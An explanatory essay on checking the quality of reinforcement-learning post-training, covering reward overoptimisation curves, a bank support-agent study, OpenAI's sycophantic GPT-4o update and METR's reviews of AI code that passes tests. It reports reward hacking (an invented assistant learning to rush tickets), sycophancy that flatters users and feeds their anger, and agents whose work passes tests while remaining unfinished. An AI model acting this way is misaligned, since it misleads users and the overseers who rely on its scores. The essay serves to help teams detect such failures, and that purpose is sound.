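With 59 hard tickets and a 5% test, the rule is to stop training if the model fixes at least 11 fewer of those tickets than it did before training. The table shows a training run in which the reward is minus one per minute and the assistant gradually learns to rush. All the figures are invented, and the last column assumes that results at different checkpoints vary independently.

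| Hard tickets rushed | Average minutes, all tickets | Hard problems fixed | All problems fixed | Chance that the rule stops training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 60% | 84.5% | 2% |
| 20% | 11.6 | 55% | 83% | 8% |
| 50% | 10.3 | 47.5% | 80.8% | 28% |
| 80% | 8.9 | 40% | 78.5% | 60% |
| 100% | 8.0 | 35% | 77% | 79% |

The reward improves at every step, so a team that watched only the reward would see no problem. The rule will probably stop this run before the end, but it could easily miss the first half of the decline. To catch a 10-point fall, a team needs either far more tickets or to notice the rushing when it reads the top-scoring episodes.

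### When the reward rises and quality doesn't

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists "reward up, eval down" as a standard symptom of a failing run. The first things to check are which part of the reward is rising and how the model is behaving. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

If the reward rises while quality stays flat, the cause may be harmless, such as the model learning to format its answers as the reward requires. But quality may also have peaked and be about to fall, so the team should read more episodes and rate the next checkpoint sooner than planned.

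Gao and colleagues made an early careful measurement of that curve in the 2022 experiments described earlier, with a large reward model in place of human judgment. For reinforcement learning, they found that the true score follows

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The formula can't tell a team in advance when to stop, because estimating α and β takes measurements of true quality.

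Gao and colleagues also found that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. So d grew roughly in proportion to the steps, which makes evenly spaced checkpoints a reasonable choice. Adding such a penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The true score peaked at almost the same distance for a larger trained model as for a smaller one, and the gap between proxy and true score was similar. More training data for the proxy helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxy was hardly better than guessing.

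Newer work has worked out how much the data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality can improve when M comparisons trained the reward model and K is the largest divergence allowed. The improvement grows roughly like

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M limits the gain. K is a limit because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't become very selective. Log M is a limit because M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and the best of m random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. Allowing more divergence than about log M therefore brings no further gain and risks damage.

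Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, collecting much more data adds only a little safety. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats of divergence. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the possible improvement by about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimised by selecting or reweighting responses, so the result may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

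Both studies concern a proxy that imitates the right judge imperfectly. More data wouldn't rescue a reward based on minutes to closing.

### A support agent from training to launch

After the last checkpoint, a trial with real customers can measure outcomes that raters can't, including repeat contact. In the invented example, distinguishing a repeat-contact rate of 9.3% from one of 13.8% takes about 790 customers per version. That sample is larger than the 59 rated tickets, but nobody has to read it.

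In November 2026, Stoianov and colleagues at T-Tech published an unusually full account of checking during training and before launch. Their agent answers questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn a bonus for inviting friends. The company wanted to increase the share of conversations closed without a human operator, which the paper calls automation. The team tracked repeat contact separately and required that fewer than 5% of reviewed conversations contain a critical error.

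The reward contains none of these three numbers. In slightly simplified form, it is

R = min(1, p(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2pq) × (0.4 + 0.6(1 − v)) × w

| Symbol | What it measures, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| p | How well the evidence that the agent looked up supports its factual claims |
| c | How much of the human operator's answer it covers, with a lower limit if it misses what the customer needs |
| q | The share of the necessary documents that it looked up |
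| v | How seriously it broke the rules for good support |
| w | A reduction for malformed or very long output |

An answer with p = 0.9, c = 0.5, q = 1, v = 0.2 and w = 1 earns (0.585 + 0.18) × 0.88, or about 0.67. If p drops to 0.5 and nothing else changes, it earns 0.37. Because p multiplies both terms in the brackets, an answer without any supporting evidence earns nothing, however complete it looks. Speed affects the reward only through w, which penalises output beyond 5,000 tokens. A stronger model exceeded that length in only 1% of cases.

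Coverage counts only the claims in the operator's answer that the agent could have checked. Human operators can see records that the agent can't, and about a quarter of their factual claims lacked full support in the agent's sources. Rewarding the agent for repeating those claims would have taught it to make claims it couldn't check.

The team based the rule score v partly on reading outputs. Professional assessors commented on 674 of the agent's answers, and the team turned their recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks for errors such as confusing the customer who sent an invitation with the friend who received it. The team kept the ten checks that the agent failed in more than 5% of conversations and significantly more often than human operators did. These checks, along with a penalty for missing the customer's need, replaced a general score for rule-following. The change lowered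 the share of answers that an AI judge flagged for unsupported or rule-breaking statements from 12.3% to 8.1%. The share of outcomes that met the customer's need rose by 10 points.

The team also tried rewarding answers that followed the structure and tone of a good operator's reply. This looked like a reasonable proxy for helpfulness, and the AI judge that measured it agreed fairly well with people (a kappa of 0.63 on 1,500 pairs of answers). The judge chose the resulting model over the final one in 74.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A nine-day randomised trial with 19,118 customers then ranked the candidates differently.

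| Candidate | Met the customer's need, offline | Automation, online | Change in operator time per customer | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on operator style | 72.4% | 78.6% | −11.0% | 2.8% |
| Trained to imitate a stronger model | 80.4% | 82.2% | −26.9% | 3.1% |
| Final reward | 71.5% | 84.4% | −28.6% | 0.9% |

The style measure favoured the candidate with the least automation, and the offline measure of meeting customers' needs was no better a guide, since it ranked the final model last. The final model probably did do better work, because assessors who didn't know which model they were reviewing found that it made the fewest critical errors. Its automation rate alone may not show this, since automation arguably measures only closure and the trial's published results leave out repeat contact.

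The team then tested that model against the company's existing rule-based bot for eight days, with more than 17,000 conversations on each side.

| Measure | Existing bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without an operator | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Repeat contact within five days | 42.7% | 39.8% |
| Average satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Closure rose and repeat contact fell, which is much better evidence than a rise in closure alone. But the advantage in repeat contact shrank from 5.2 points after two days to 2.9 after five, so some customers may have just come back later. The small drop in satisfaction could be due to chance. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, assessors found critical errors in 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 1.6%.

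These results cover one language, one narrow subject and one company, whose own staff ran the tests. The agent can look things up but can't change anything in a customer's account. The test compared whole systems, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the reward rather than from better documents and tools. During four weeks of monitoring after launch, average satisfaction was about 4.1, lower than either version scored in the test. The cause isn't clear, because there was no longer a comparison group and the mix of customers may have changed.

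### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

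OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

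The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If people tend to approve of being agreed with, the reward and the test will both favour an agreeable model. A measure of quality has to use a different kind of signal from the reward, and different people have to collect it.

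The testers' unease looks justified in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine, and a company that stopped for every such feeling would release very little. An easier response would have been to ask whether the new model agreed too readily and rate some replies from both models. If the old model did so in 20% of replies and the new one in 35%, rating about 135 replies from each would probably have revealed the difference.

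In the week after the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These commitments don't show how the company has since resolved conflicts between judgment and A/B tests.

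### Code that passes its tests

Programming should be one of the easier fields in which to measure quality, because automated tests can run in seconds. Many coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the AI's change to a program passes a set of tests. But before accepting a change, the program's maintainers also want readable code, documentation, and new tests that will catch future faults.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared test results with human review. METR, which evaluates AI systems, gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's work passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to accept. Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting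 problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original tasks took.

So the work that passed the tests was useful but unfinished. But the sample was very small, and the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers. METR (2026) addressed both problems by asking four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, without telling them who had written what. It concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

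In that study, METR also measured how unreliable the maintainers were by having them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore judged the AI changes against 68% instead of 100%, which reduced the average gap between test results and maintainers' decisions from 35 percentage points to 24. Drafts of known quality, which an audit should include anyway, would give a support team the same kind of baseline.

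METR points out that the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest models in the study dated from 2025. With better instructions, the agents might also have avoided many of the rejections. The result shows that passing tests overstates how much finished work an agent produces, but it doesn't show that agents can't meet the higher standard.

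Benchmark designers have begun to score code against what maintainers would require before accepting it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down those requirements for each change. A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Each task's author must also try to get a passing score with bad work, as a lazy programmer might, then write four solutions of different quality to check that they receive different scores.

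Cognition released the second version, *FrontierCode 2.0*, in October 2026 with stricter requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on the new one, and GPT-6 Astra went from 53.3% to 42.8%. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, moving from third to last among the six models compared. The stricter requirements evidently separate models that had scored similarly. But the new tasks are also larger, with 89% more lines of code to change on average, so nobody can say how much of each fall is due to the stricter requirements.

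### The cost of rating, and tired raters

Good measures of quality take a long time to build. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks spent more than 40 hours on each, or more than 6,000 hours for the 150 tasks in the first version.

A support team's routine is much less demanding, but rating 59 hard tickets at each of eight checkpoints still means 472 ratings. At the 10 to 15 conversations a day that raters managed in the voice-agent study described earlier, that is 31 to 47 working days for one person. Rating 430 tickets each time would take 229 to 344 days. The team can save time by using a calibrated AI judge for most checkpoints and having people rate the first, the last and any that look suspicious.

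People who rate hundreds of similar replies also get tired, and may start approving anything that sounds plausible. The team can limit each person's daily load, mix replies from different checkpoints, and repeat a few replies to check whether each rater gives the same verdict twice. If a rater reverses many verdicts by the end of the day, the daily load is too high.

Rating errors can come from software as well as fatigue. Stoianov and colleagues found that human raters had flagged errors in 139 of 1,025 answers because the rating software garbled currency symbols that the agent had written correctly. The team discovered the fault only by reviewing cases where the human raters and the AI judge disagreed, which is worth doing with at least a small sample.

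### When the check becomes a target

A measure kept out of the reward can still mislead if the team uses it to choose a checkpoint. If the team rates ten checkpoints and launches the one with the best score, luck will have affected the choice. Suppose all ten really fix 60% of hard problems. With 59 tickets, each measured score has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores will be about 1.54 standard errors too high on average, so the winner will appear to fix about 70%.

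Small samples make this worse. Verma describes an evaluation whose ranking of models changed when it grew from 36 examples to 500. A score of 60% on 36 examples has a standard error of about 8 points, so a team comparing several close candidates would mostly be choosing by chance.

A team can also gradually fit the reward to the particular tickets and raters in its check without meaning to, if it changes the reward whenever the ratings are poor and keeps only the changes that improve them. The problem is more obvious when the check becomes part of the reward. Once Stoianov and colleagues had trained their agent on the ten checks, passing them was no longer independent evidence of good work.

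To avoid being misled by repeated use of one test set, teams usually hold back a second set of tickets until they have made their choice. Stoianov and colleagues compared many rewards on the same 500 conversations, and they acknowledge that this may have made the results look better than they should. They had reserved another 500 conversations from two weeks later to test the final model and the model trained by imitation. The AI judge flagged 8.6% of the final model's answers on the first set and 7.1% on the second. For the imitation model, the figures were 13.6% and 11.2%. Both models did slightly better on the second set and the final model stayed ahead, so reusing the first set doesn't seem to have misled the team much.

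A reserved set works this way only once. If the chosen model fails on it and the team goes back to change the reward, they need fresh tickets to test the next candidate. A support company receives new tickets every day, so the main work is rating them.
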